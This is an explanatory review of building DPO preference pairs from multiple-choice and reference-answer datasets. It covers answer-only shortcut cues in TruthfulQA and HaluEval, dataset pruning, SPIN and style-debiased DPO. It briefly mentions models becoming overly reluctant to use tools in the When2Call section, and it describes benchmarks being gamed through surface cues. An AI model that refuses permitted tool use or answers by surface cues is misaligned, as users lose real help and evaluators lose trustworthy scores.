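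Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect modest gains from choosing rejected responses carefully in DPO. In their analysis, the quality of the chosen response limits how good the trained model can be, and once the two responses are different enough, making the rejected one worse adds little. For multiple-choice pairs, this suggests first checking whether a chosen response such as "Canberra" is the kind of answer the finished model should give.

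### Pairs built for a science exam

Three Hugging Face users have published detailed accounts of training Mistral-7B, an open model, on pairs built from multiple-choice questions. All three aimed to improve its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult school science questions. The standard test calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text after the question, adjusts for the option's length, and takes the highest-scoring option as the answer, so the model never writes one itself.

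nevertmr, in *mistral-7b-qlora-dpo*, listed the options in the prompt and used their text as the responses. Questions with five or eight options first lost some distractors at random, so that each of the 3,500 questions had four options and gave three pairs. psymon, in *AIRE-ARC-Mistral-7B-SFT-MIO-FP16*, left the options out and ran supervised fine-tuning first. The fine-tuned model then scored every wrong option, and psymon kept up to three of the most plausible. For a question with four options this meant keeping them all, so the selection mattered mainly for the questions with eight, which were just under half the total. ingeol, in *Mistral-7B · ARC-Challenge (CPT → DPO)*, also left the options out, and began by training the model on science prose, including passages that accompany one of the question sets.

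| | nevertmr | psymon | ingeol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Preference pairs | 10,500 | 47,087 | Not stated |
| Loss | DPO | MIO, a relative of DPO | DPO |
| Trained on ARC's own training questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score before the preference stage | 61.35% | 59.20% (validation set) | 61.95% |
| Score after it | 65.27% | 73.24% (validation set) | 75.26% |

The preference stage raised the score in every case, by between 4 and 14 points. nevertmr made the most direct comparison with supervised fine-tuning, training on CommonsenseQA both ways. DPO reached 64.16%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the original model's score to 56.83%.

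The larger gains could come from leaving the options out of the prompt, from using ARC's own training questions, or from different amounts of training. nevertmr describes the pairs as matching the test exactly, but the test prompt that ingeol reproduces has no list of options, so the other two projects match it more closely. ingeol credits the combination of science prose and DPO, since the prose alone added only half a point and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO reached about 65%. Without a score for DPO applied directly to the original model, it is unclear whether the prose contributed much.

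psymon's scoring also shows how many pairs concern mistakes the model was making. A wrong option beat the correct one in 3,081 of 15,698 questions, or about a fifth. In the rest, the model already ranked the gold answer first. Training on these questions could still widen the gap, but it had no wrong ranking to correct.

All these scores come from ranking a few given options, so they do not show whether the model would write the correct answer unprompted. Part of the gain could also come from surface cues in the options' wording. psymon also found that accuracy fell by about 3 points on the humanities and social science parts of MMLU, a broad exam that asks for a letter. It fell much more when the correct letter was B or D than when it was A or C. The training pairs contained no letters, so an uneven spread of correct letters in the answer key could not have caused this directly.

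### Wrong behaviours as distractors

In When2Call, a dataset about when a model should call a tool, the options describe kinds of behaviour rather than facts. Ross and colleagues started from existing questions with correct tool calls and used Mixtral 8x22B to write two variants of each. One omits a detail that the tool needs, so the correct response is to ask for it. The other is a request for something related that the tool cannot provide, so the correct response is to admit being unable to answer. Mixtral also wrote the wrong options for each version.

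Because the rejected response is drawn at random from the three wrong behaviours, the same behaviour is correct in some pairs and wrong in others, and the model has to read the question to tell which applies. The exception is answering directly, which is always wrong because every question requires a tool. About a third of these rejected responses are direct answers, so a model can learn never to answer directly without comparing the question with the tools. The test would not expose this shortcut, because direct answers are always wrong there too. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that every question requires a tool does not fit real tasks, such as arithmetic, that a model could do with or without one.

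Half the training pairs instead contrast a correct tool call with a corrupted one. Ross and colleagues added these pairs to stop the model from becoming too reluctant to use tools. The model learns the details of a call from these pairs and learns when to make a call from the others.

The table compares models trained on ordinary tool-calling data with models also trained on When2Call, either by supervised fine-tuning or with preference pairs. F1 is a score out of 100 that gives each kind of behaviour equal weight. The first F1 column is based on the likelihood of the four written options, and the second on a judge model's classification of what the trained model writes. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark and show how often the model makes the correct tool call and how often it makes no call when no tool fits.

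| Model and training | F1, likelihood | F1, judge | Right call | Refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary data | 29.7 | 27.9 | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 48.1 | 48.6 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference pairs | 51.0 | 64.3 | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary data | 31.9 | 34.8 | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 49.4 | 57.1 | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference pairs | 52.4 | 66.1 | 62.5% | 78.1% |

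Preference training did better than supervised fine-tuning on every measure. Supervised fine-tuning made both models worse at making the right call, whereas preference training avoided more than a third of that loss in the smaller model and all of it in the larger one. However, only the preference run used the corrupted calls, which were meant to protect this skill, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to contrasting right and wrong behaviours.

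The size of the advantage also depends on how F1 is measured. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it is about 3 points when scored by likelihood and almost 16 when scored by the judge. Ross and colleagues suspect that the training pairs also taught the models to prefer particular phrasings for asking a question or declining to answer. A model trained towards one way of declining may give a low likelihood to the benchmark's wording, even though it would decline correctly in its own words.

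### Distractors compared with the model's own mistakes

The closest comparison between human-written distractors and sampled mistakes comes from a different task, writing distractors for school mathematics questions. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take a question and a description of a mistake, and produce the wrong answer that the mistake leads to. If the question is "130% of 40" and the student finds 13% instead, the correct output is 5.2, but a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning wrote 12.

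The dataset has 1,434 questions with three distractors each, and a teacher's description of the mistake behind every distractor. One set of pairs used the distractor that matched the described mistake as the chosen response and the question's other distractors as rejected responses. The other set used the model's own outputs as rejected responses when they did not match the teacher's answer. Parikh and colleagues also trained models on the reverse task, describing the mistake behind a given wrong answer. The table shows the percentage correct on each task.

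| Rejected responses | Writing the wrong answer | Describing the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 44.76 | 46.68 |
| Other human-written responses | 51.44 | 57.02 |
| The model's own non-matching outputs | 51.56 | 57.18 |

The two sources of rejected responses were practically tied when DPO alternated with supervised fine-tuning. With DPO alone, they were still close for writing wrong answers (47.68 and 47.98), but human-written responses were clearly better for describing mistakes (53.96 against 49.34). One possible reason is that Parikh and colleagues rejected any output that did not match the teacher's text exactly. Exact matching works for numbers, but it would reject a correct description in different words, and DPO would then have made that description less likely.

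No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare distractors with a model's own sampled mistakes as rejected responses for a DPO model that answers the questions. Guo and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the role of distractors as deliberately difficult negatives "remains unexplored". Their results are slight evidence for sampled mistakes, since distractors that tempted the model being trained worked better than those that tempted the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, by 2.1 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen. But a distractor has the advantage of being wrong unless the dataset contains an error. By contrast, when Yamamoto and Kawahara sampled a model's answers to questions about a collection of stories it had trained on, about two thirds of the answers meant to serve as rejected responses were factually correct.

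## Telling right answers from wrong ones without the question

Shuffling the options and writing every response in the same form prevents the artefacts that a builder might add. The source dataset can still contain others, because its writers may have worded the right answers differently from the wrong ones. The question-hidden test checks for such differences by removing the question and measuring how often a person, a model or a simple rule still picks the gold answer. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a score well above that means the options themselves help to identify the answer.

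A high score does not always point to a flaw. Given only "Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth", a reader who knows Australia might guess that the missing question asks for the capital and pick Canberra. But if the options are "No, that is a myth" and "Yes, every time", a reader can pick the first just from knowing that right answers in the dataset usually begin with "No". A model trained with DPO on such pairs could learn to favour answers that begin with "No" without learning any facts.

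### Models that receive only the options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of commonsense reasoning) without the questions. Each prompt began with a few solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, which chose the gold answer 58.5% of the time.

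To see whether the models had memorised the tests, Balepur and colleagues restored the question but either put the gold answer in all four positions, left the options blank or omitted them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the baseline. They therefore probably hadn't memorised the letters, though they could still have remembered the text of some right answers.

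The next test checked for cues within single options by having the models judge each option separately as true or false, without the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something from comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better judging the options separately.

This difference matters for preference pairs because DPO computes the likelihood of each response separately. If the prompt does not list the options, the model cannot compare "Canberra" with "Sydney" when it computes the likelihood of either. A cue that depends on the other options, such as being the only even number among four, then cannot have an effect, but a cue within one response, such as its length, still can.

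Finally, the models guessed the missing question from the options and then answered their own question. They were about as accurate as in the ordinary options-only test. In a sample of 43 ARC questions where LLaMA-2 guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the gold answer, 42% of its guesses had the same meaning as the real question. Some of the models' success therefore came from knowledge and reasoning.

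More recent models also do well without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) cautions against treating every such success as a shortcut. Questions that models could answer from the options alone were also much easier for them in the normal test, but questions that *BenchMarker* flagged as containing shortcuts were slightly harder.

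Training a model on the options reveals more than prompting it does. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out items.

| Dataset | Guessing | Fine-tuned on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
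| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, binary version | 50% | 83% |

Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. DPO also trains the model, so the fine-tuned scores are a better guide to what a model could learn from these options during DPO. They are only approximate, because the classifier could compare the options and may sometimes have inferred the question.

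Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options from GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU, and the classifier's lead over guessing grew from 14 to 31 points. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier can use any difference in style to tell them apart. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce such problems. Models that are only prompted score lower on it, but the fine-tuned classifier did even better on it than on the original.

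### TruthfulQA and HaluEval

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice version, each question has one right answer and several wrong ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that many questions could be answered by comparing the options.

One TruthfulQA question is about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", and its options include smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. Such paraphrases are common because the answers were first written as references for grading free-form responses, where it is useful to cover several wordings. A second rule is to pick the option least like the others.

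On a sample of 256 questions, guessing would score 22.4% and always picking the odd one out would score 73%. Turner and Kurzeja combined the two rules in a decision tree that would score 79.6% if applied perfectly, although an error in their labelling may have slightly inflated this figure. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the question, the tree scored 66.6%.

Length is a simpler cue in HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise hallucinated answers, meaning fluent but false ones. In its question-answering part, labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated is right 93.3% of the time. The best length rules for the dialogue and summary parts are right 82.6% and 67.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%, 72.4% and 58.5% on the three parts.

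A model trained with DPO on prompts that omit the options could not use the decision tree, because each of the tree's rules requires comparing several answers, but it could use the length rule, which requires only a single response.

TruthfulQA's creators replied that models were probably not using the comparison rules much. Their original scoring method has a model rate each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options to find the odd one out. It is now common to show all the options together, so they checked that setup with a binary version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. Nearly all models scored higher on the binary version, but a model that gained a lot from comparing several options should have scored higher on the original questions, which have more options. This evidence is a little weak, because guessing alone scores 50% on the binary version and about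 22% on the original.

Their reply also concerns models that have not trained on TruthfulQA. Turner and Kurzeja gave 256 solved examples from the dataset to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which then scored 95.5%, compared with a published record of 80.8% at the time. The model might have learned the cues from those examples, or it might only have learned that the questions were about misconceptions.

For the binary version, the creators chose wrong answers similar in format and length to the right ones where possible. This removed the paraphrases, but Chandak and colleagues still reached 83% on this version without the question, so other cues remained.

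### Six features of the wording

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for cues that a person could interpret. They measured six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges with words such as "probably", its number of words, their average length, and the share of its words that are distinct. They then used logistic regression to classify answers as right or wrong from a weighted sum of these features, and tested it on questions not used to set the weights.

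On the 790 questions in binary TruthfulQA, this classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.715. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC measures the problem for preference pairs only approximately, because it compares answers across the dataset, whereas DPO compares two answers to the same question.

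AUC is more informative than accuracy when right and wrong answers are not equally common. OpenBookQA has three wrong options for every right one, so labelling every answer wrong would give 75% accuracy. The six features also reach 75% accuracy on this dataset, but their AUC is only 0.542.

| Dataset | AUC from the six features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval question answering | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (medical answers) | 0.821 |
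| TruthfulQA, binary version | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.641 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.578 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.542 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.509 |

In TruthfulQA the main cue is negation. About 25% of right answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of wrong ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. The cue is partly valid, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. But a model that learned to deny whatever a question suggests would answer wrongly whenever the suggestion was true.

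Length is the main cue in HaluEval, where right answers average 2.3 words and wrong ones 11.2. In TruthfulQA the difference is small and reversed, with averages of 9.4 words for right answers and 8.6 for wrong ones. HaluEval pairs would therefore push a model strongly towards short answers, while TruthfulQA pairs would push it slightly towards long ones. Combining 10,000 HaluEval pairs with 790 TruthfulQA pairs would not cancel the bias, since the chosen response would still be about 8 words shorter on average than the rejected one.

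Builders who use HaluBench, a collection of hallucination tests, can also pick up the HaluEval cue, because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come directly from HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.971 on that portion.

A dataset with a low AUC may still contain cues that these six features do not capture. On PIQA, for instance, a classifier with access to the full wording might score higher than 0.509.

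### Removing the pairs with the strongest cues

Namjoo and colleagues also propose a way to clean a dataset, called Audit-Prune. For each pair, they subtract the wrong answer's features from the right answer's and divide each difference by that feature's standard deviation across the dataset, so that word counts and negation counts are on the same scale. The pair's score is then:

```
score = sum over features of |w| · |gap|,
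        counting only features where the pair's gap
        has the same sign as the dataset's average gap
```

Here w is the weight that the logistic regression gives the feature. Suppose the weight is 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for word count, and right answers across the dataset tend to have more negations and more words. In one pair, the right answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher than the wrong one in negations but 0.5 standard deviations lower in word count. The score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Word count adds nothing because the right answer in this pair is shorter, contrary to the trend across the dataset.

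The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates all the scores and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then restores any removed pair that does not push the AUC above the limit. Removing pairs in the order of their initial scores, without recalculating, never brought the AUC below 0.583.

With an AUC limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs. Their AUC was 0.528, and the six-feature classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. AFLite, an older method that removes the pairs a classifier finds easiest to predict from numerical representations of the text, left an AUC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it directly targets the six features used to calculate the AUC.

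Pruning affected some topics much more than others. It kept only 1 of 10 questions about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition, but all 11 questions whose answer depends on the speaker's location. Fourteen models ranked in a similar order on the cleaned and full sets, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. The average for random subsets of the same size was 0.961. Pruning also requires enough pairs in which the cue is weak or reversed, and HaluEval, which Namjoo and colleagues did not prune, probably has few.

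### Reversing the cues

If a classifier relies on a cue, it should do badly when the cue points to the wrong answer. Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 new questions about misconceptions. A language model wrote right answers of 7 to 10 words with no negations or hedges. The wrong answers had 13 to 18 words, one hedge, and two or three negations, including one at the start. For a question about juice cleanses, the right answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the wrong one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second model and then the researchers checked the answers.

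They also made 131 ordinary factual questions, telling the model not to think about style. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either all 790 TruthfulQA pairs, the cleaned set of 476, or random sets of 476. The first three rows below show averages across the nine models.

| Training pairs | Reversed cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
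| All 790 | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Random 476 | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| Cleaned 476 | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| Six features only, all 790 | 0.0% | 59.5% |
| Six features only, cleaned 476 | 0.0% | 67.9% |

Cleaning helped when the cues were reversed, significantly for five of the nine models. SmolLM2-1.7B improved the most, from 42.7% to 63.4%. On ordinary questions, cleaning made no significant difference for any model. These results are good evidence that classifiers trained on TruthfulQA pick up its cues. However, the classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B reached only 45.0% after cleaning, still below chance, so it probably continued to use some of the cues.

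The six-feature classifier scored zero even after training on the cleaned pairs. Cleaning leaves its weights small, but the reversed answers differ so sharply on the features that even small weights rank every pair wrongly. Some of the wrong answers are awkward sentences that few people would write, so the test is harsher than normal use.

### A preference for longer options

Models can prefer long options even without training on a biased set. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested models that handle images and text by asking them to match a photograph of a bird, dog, car, aircraft or dish to one of four descriptions. GPT-4o wrote four versions of each question: all options long, all short, only the correct one short, and only the correct one long. The table gives percentage accuracy on birds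 when the descriptions did not name the species.

| Model | All short | Only correct short | All long | Only correct long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 45.2 | 71.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 66.0 | 44.3 | 71.7 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 65.3 | 80.0 |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues compare both versions with uneven option lengths to the version in which all options are long. Every model does worse when only the correct option is short, but part of the drop occurs because a short description contains fewer details to recognise. A comparison with the version in which all options are short avoids this problem, and there GPT-4o and o4-mini still lose about 18 and 22 points, whereas Claude loses nothing. All three gain when only the correct option is long, though they may be responding to its detail as well as its length.

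The preference for long options grew stronger when the researchers blurred the images, as expected if models rely on length when they have little other information. Naming the species in the options weakened it. With the species named, GPT-4o scored 80.3% when the correct option was the only short one and 95.8% when it was the only long one.

Text-only models have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) lengthened either the right option or a wrong one without adding information useful for answering the question, and the models handled the change badly. A builder therefore cannot assume that a model starts with no length preference. Pairs from HaluEval would counteract a preference for long answers and might reverse it.

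### Whether DPO picks up the cues

None of these experiments trains a language model with DPO. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) tests most directly whether DPO picks up a cue, by planting one in the prompt. In 8,000 CommonsenseQA questions, Jia and Wu wrote "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. The chosen response was the correct letter, and the rejected response was a random wrong letter. After training Qwen3-8B on these pairs, they moved the "5" to a wrong option and checked which letter the model gave the highest probability.

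| Training | Marked wrong option rated highest | Same option without any marks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 80.9% | 6.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 61.9% | 14.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.0% | 6.0% |

DPO clearly taught the model to use the mark, and the effect was stronger at the smaller β. At β = 0.5 the model rated A highest on every question, so we can't learn anything about the mark from that run. The results also cover only the model's first choice of letter, because the DPO models started writing out their reasoning and the researchers' short test ended before the models reached an answer.

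A mark that is always right is a much stronger cue than the cues in ordinary datasets. Jia and Wu varied the mark's reliability only in supervised fine-tuning. On ARC, a model followed a misleading mark 94.6% of the time if the mark had always been right during training, but only 5.3% of the time if it had been right in half the questions. TruthfulQA's negations might therefore have little effect on a model that can already answer the questions, but length is a reliable enough cue in HaluEval to be a serious concern.

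In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used DPO to improve Llama-3.2-3B's ability to detect hallucinations. They trained it on pairs from HaluEval and MedHallu, the two datasets with the highest AUCs in the table, with reference answers as the chosen responses and hallucinated answers as the rejected ones. The model's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 78.2% on MedHallu and from 73.2% to 76.7% on HaluEval.

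The main experiments do not control for length, so some of the improvement could come from cues in the answers. But the HaluEval result is far below the 93.3% that a length rule achieves on question answering, which suggests that the model was not simply applying that rule. The model also improved by 2.5 to 6.4 points on three datasets outside its training data, so a shortcut specific to HaluEval is less likely to explain all of the improvement, though the other datasets may contain similar cues.

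An older experiment suggests that the wording of TruthfulQA's answers affects what models learn from them through DPO. In *GRATH*, Chen, Song and Li (2024) trained a model on 700 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 117. They then rewrote the training answers in a Shakespearean style, and the further they moved from the original wording, the less truthful the trained model was on the test. One explanation is that the model partly learns from the original pairs how right answers in TruthfulQA sound, which helps on a test with the same style. But heavy rewriting could also have damaged the content of the answers, and Chen and colleagues did not test the trained models on answers with reversed cues.

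## The reference answer against the model's own answer

With a reference-answer dataset, the simplest source of rejected responses is the model's own answers. The builder uses the reference answer as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a training procedure built around such pairs. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and had it answer 50,000 prompts from its own fine-tuning data. The answer in the data became the chosen response and the model's answer became the rejected one. After two passes through the pairs, the trained model became the new reference policy and generated new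 rejected responses. SPIN allows several loss functions, but with the logistic loss that Chen and colleagues chose, each round has the same form as DPO.

SPIN never checks whether an answer is right. One of the printed pairs asks how people in Southampton usually commute. The chosen response includes a disclaimer about having no current data and suggests buses, while the rejected one gives exact figures for cars (55%) and other transport. After one round of training, the model's response also began with a disclaimer about having no current data. That may be an improvement, because the model probably made up the percentages. But cars could still be the right answer, and SPIN has no step that would detect this.

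The aim of SPIN is to make the model's answers indistinguishable from those in the data. Chen and colleagues prove that training comes to rest only when the two have the same distribution. They also derive the ideal result of a single round:

```
π_next(y|x)  ∝  π_now(y|x) · [p_data(y|x) / π_now(y|x)]^(1/β)
```

Here p_data is the distribution of reference answers, and π_now and π_next are the model before and after the round. Suppose 80% of the model's answers are full sentences, compared with 50% of the reference answers, and the two sets are otherwise alike. At β = 1, one perfect round lowers the model's share to 50%. At β = 0.5 it overshoots to 20%, and at the common value of 0.1 almost no full sentences remain. Real training stops well short of this but moves in the same direction. The formula does not include correctness, so true answers and short answers both gain probability if they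 are more common among the reference answers than among the model's.

The model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than 1 point, so contrasting the reference answers with the model's own did help. The paper describes the reference answers as human, but they came from dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

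### Correct answers labelled as rejected

SPIN treats style as part of what the model should learn. A builder who wants to teach facts faces two problems.

The first is that the model's answer may already be right but worded differently from the reference. If it answers the Australian question with "The capital is Canberra, chosen in 1908 as a compromise", DPO lowers the probability of the whole sentence, including the name of the city and the date. If the model had written exactly "Canberra", the chosen and rejected log-probabilities would cancel and the pair would have no effect.

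The second problem is that the two responses have different authors, so even when the model is wrong, the chosen response is always in the dataset's style and the rejected one is always in the model's.

The two problems make each other worse, because the more questions the model answers correctly, the more these pairs teach style relative to correctness. Let p be the share of pairs in which the sampled answer is wrong. Correctness differs by 1 in those pairs and by 0 in the rest, so its average difference is p. If style differs by 1 in every pair, its average difference is 1. In a log-linear policy, the first DPO step then changes the weight on style 1/p times as much as the weight on correctness. That is twice as much if the model gets half the questions wrong, and ten times as much if it gets a tenth wrong.

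### What happened on QuALITY

Yamamoto and Kawahara measured the damage in models answering questions about texts they had been trained on, without access to the texts. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the 265 articles in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. This raised its score on the test's four-option questions from 41.24% to 56.21%. They then built 52,582 preference pairs from new questions about the same articles. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and the chosen responses, which give brief reasoning followed by the answer.

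GPT-5 mini also judged the rejected responses, this time with access to the article, and rated about two thirds of them factually correct. In one pair, the question is how the last man on Earth feels about the Chrysler Building. Both responses describe his isolation and pick option C. The main difference is that the rejected one is longer and also writes out the option's text. The estimate of two thirds depends on how strict the judging is. When GPT-5 mini compared multiple-choice responses with only the gold answer, it accepted about 89% of them.

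The table shows each run's test accuracy at its best point during training and at the end. The original DPO settings use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

| Training on the pairs | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.21% | 56.21% |
| DPO, original settings | 52.77% | 47.01% |
| DPO, half the learning rate | 56.01% | 54.64% |
| DPO, only pairs with a wrong rejected response | 56.45% | 55.99% |
| DPO with a length correction | 57.32% | 57.32% |
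| Yamamoto and Kawahara's method | 59.17% | 57.98% |

At its original settings, DPO left the model worse than before at every point measured. Part of the drop came from answers in an unreadable format. Halving the learning rate made the drop smaller but did not improve the model.

Dropping the pairs with a correct rejected response barely helped. Even the best combination of filter and learning rate reached only 56.79%. Filtering doesn't fix the second problem, because the remaining pairs still contrast GPT-5 mini's style with the model's.

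### Inverting the pairs

The alternative is to keep the pairs with a correct sampled answer and swap their labels. Yamamoto and Kawahara call this style-debiased DPO. The sentence about Canberra and 1908 becomes the chosen response, and the bare gold answer becomes the rejected one. Since both are right, the swap should teach the model no false facts, but it reverses the push on style. The weight on the swapped pairs is set so that the two pushes balance. With N pairs, a style push of s from each, and a weight w on each swapped pair, the sum is:

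```
pairs with a wrong sampled answer:     N · p · s
swapped pairs:                        −N · (1 − p) · w · s
the total is zero when                 w = p / (1 − p)
```

On QuALITY, p is about 1/3, so w is about 1/2. Out of every three pairs, one pushes the model towards the style of the reference answers at full strength, and two push it away at half strength each. These pushes cancel, leaving the difference in correctness from the first pair.

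The swapped pairs are ties, since both responses are correct and differ only in style. Moya and colleagues label ties at random, which weakens the other pairs' push towards one style but does not cancel it. Fixed labels can cancel it if three assumptions hold.

The first is that a pair's margin is the sum of a part due to facts and a part due to style. The second is that the style part is the same in every pair, which is only roughly true. In the multiple-choice pairs, the chosen responses averaged 61 words, the wrong sampled answers 146 and the correct ones 134. The balance therefore leaves an average length difference of about 4 words per pair, compared with more than 70 in ordinary DPO.

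The third assumption is that training stays close to its starting point, because the proof covers only the first step. When Yamamoto and Kawahara used the higher learning rate, their method also collapsed, from a peak of 56.61% to 50.56% at the end. The balance also does not remove the second way a spurious weight can arise, in which style correlates with correctness from pair to pair.

Swapping the labels also made the model less likely to stop after answering, because the gold response, which always ends with its answer and then a marker that stops the text, was now the rejected one in two thirds of the pairs. In early runs, the model repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara left the marker out of the log-probabilities, which reduced the repetition but did not end it. They also added a penalty for making a correct sampled answer less likely than it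 was under the reference policy.

The paper attributes the gain to the swap, because accuracy falls from 59.17% to 55.82% without it. But those two runs used different learning rates. At the same rate, accuracy is 56.61% with the swap and 55.82% without it. Ordinary DPO at the lower rate, trained only on the pairs that the judge had marked wrong with the article in view, is a better comparison. It reached 56.13%, about 3 points below the full method.

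The full method's advantage over the length correction is less certain. Across three random seeds, the full method's best score ranged from 56.57% to 59.91%, and its final score averaged 56.83%. The length correction was run once and finished at 57.32%.

### Longer answers

The methods also changed how much the model wrote. Before DPO, its answers on the QuALITY test averaged 28 words. Ordinary DPO at the lower learning rate cut this to 15. The length correction, which counts the same number of tokens from each response, cut it to 2, just enough for "Answer: D". Style-debiased DPO raised the average to 200.

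If the style pushes had cancelled throughout training, answers should have stayed near 28 words long. Their length grew sevenfold, so the method seems to have replaced a push towards short answers with one towards long ones. This could explain part of the accuracy gain, because a model that writes out what it recalls before choosing an option may choose better. One test question was why a character called Baxter could not use his own bathroom. The other two models immediately chose the wrong option, that it was out of order. The style-debiased model first retold the part of the story about the locked door, then correctly answered that Baxter was trying to sneak off the ship.

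Recalling the story did not always help. On 443 questions, the style-debiased model was reliably right and both the earlier model and ordinary DPO were reliably wrong, but on 303 questions the reverse was true. When the style-debiased model was wrong, its answer was typically a coherent but false version of the story.

### Facts that change over time

The second experiment provides stronger evidence. It uses AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change, such as a footballer's club. In one case from the dataset, Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal until 1976, and the model has to give his club for the period in the question. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained three models on 8,819 such cases and built pairs from the models' answers, including 387,287 pairs for Llama. Scores are the share of questions answered correctly.

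| Model | Sampled answers that were wrong | Before DPO | DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage to the model with the fewest wrong answers among its rejected responses, and almost none to the model whose rejected responses were mostly wrong. We would expect this order if the harm comes from suppressing correct answers, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Length is a less likely cause here. Llama's sampled answers averaged 7 words and the gold answers 3, but the sampled answer was longer in only 57% of Llama's pairs.

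Gemma's result also weakens the idea that longer answers explain the whole benefit of style-debiased DPO. Its answers averaged 10 words both before and after training, yet its score rose by 0.232.

Llama's average answer length, by contrast, rose from 6 words to 272. About 18% of its answers were longer than 1,000 words, and these consisted mostly of one or two sentences repeated over and over. Nearly all of them still passed the test, because an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected fact and does not contradict it.

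GPT-5 mini both judged the pairs and marked the AToKE test, and no person checked its decisions. The AToKE runs used only one seed, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the gap between DPO and the alternative on Llama and Qwen, because the gap is so wide. It is harder to rule out that GPT-5 mini made the same error in both roles, though the QuALITY test avoids this problem by scoring an answer letter.

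### The same fault in tests of reward models

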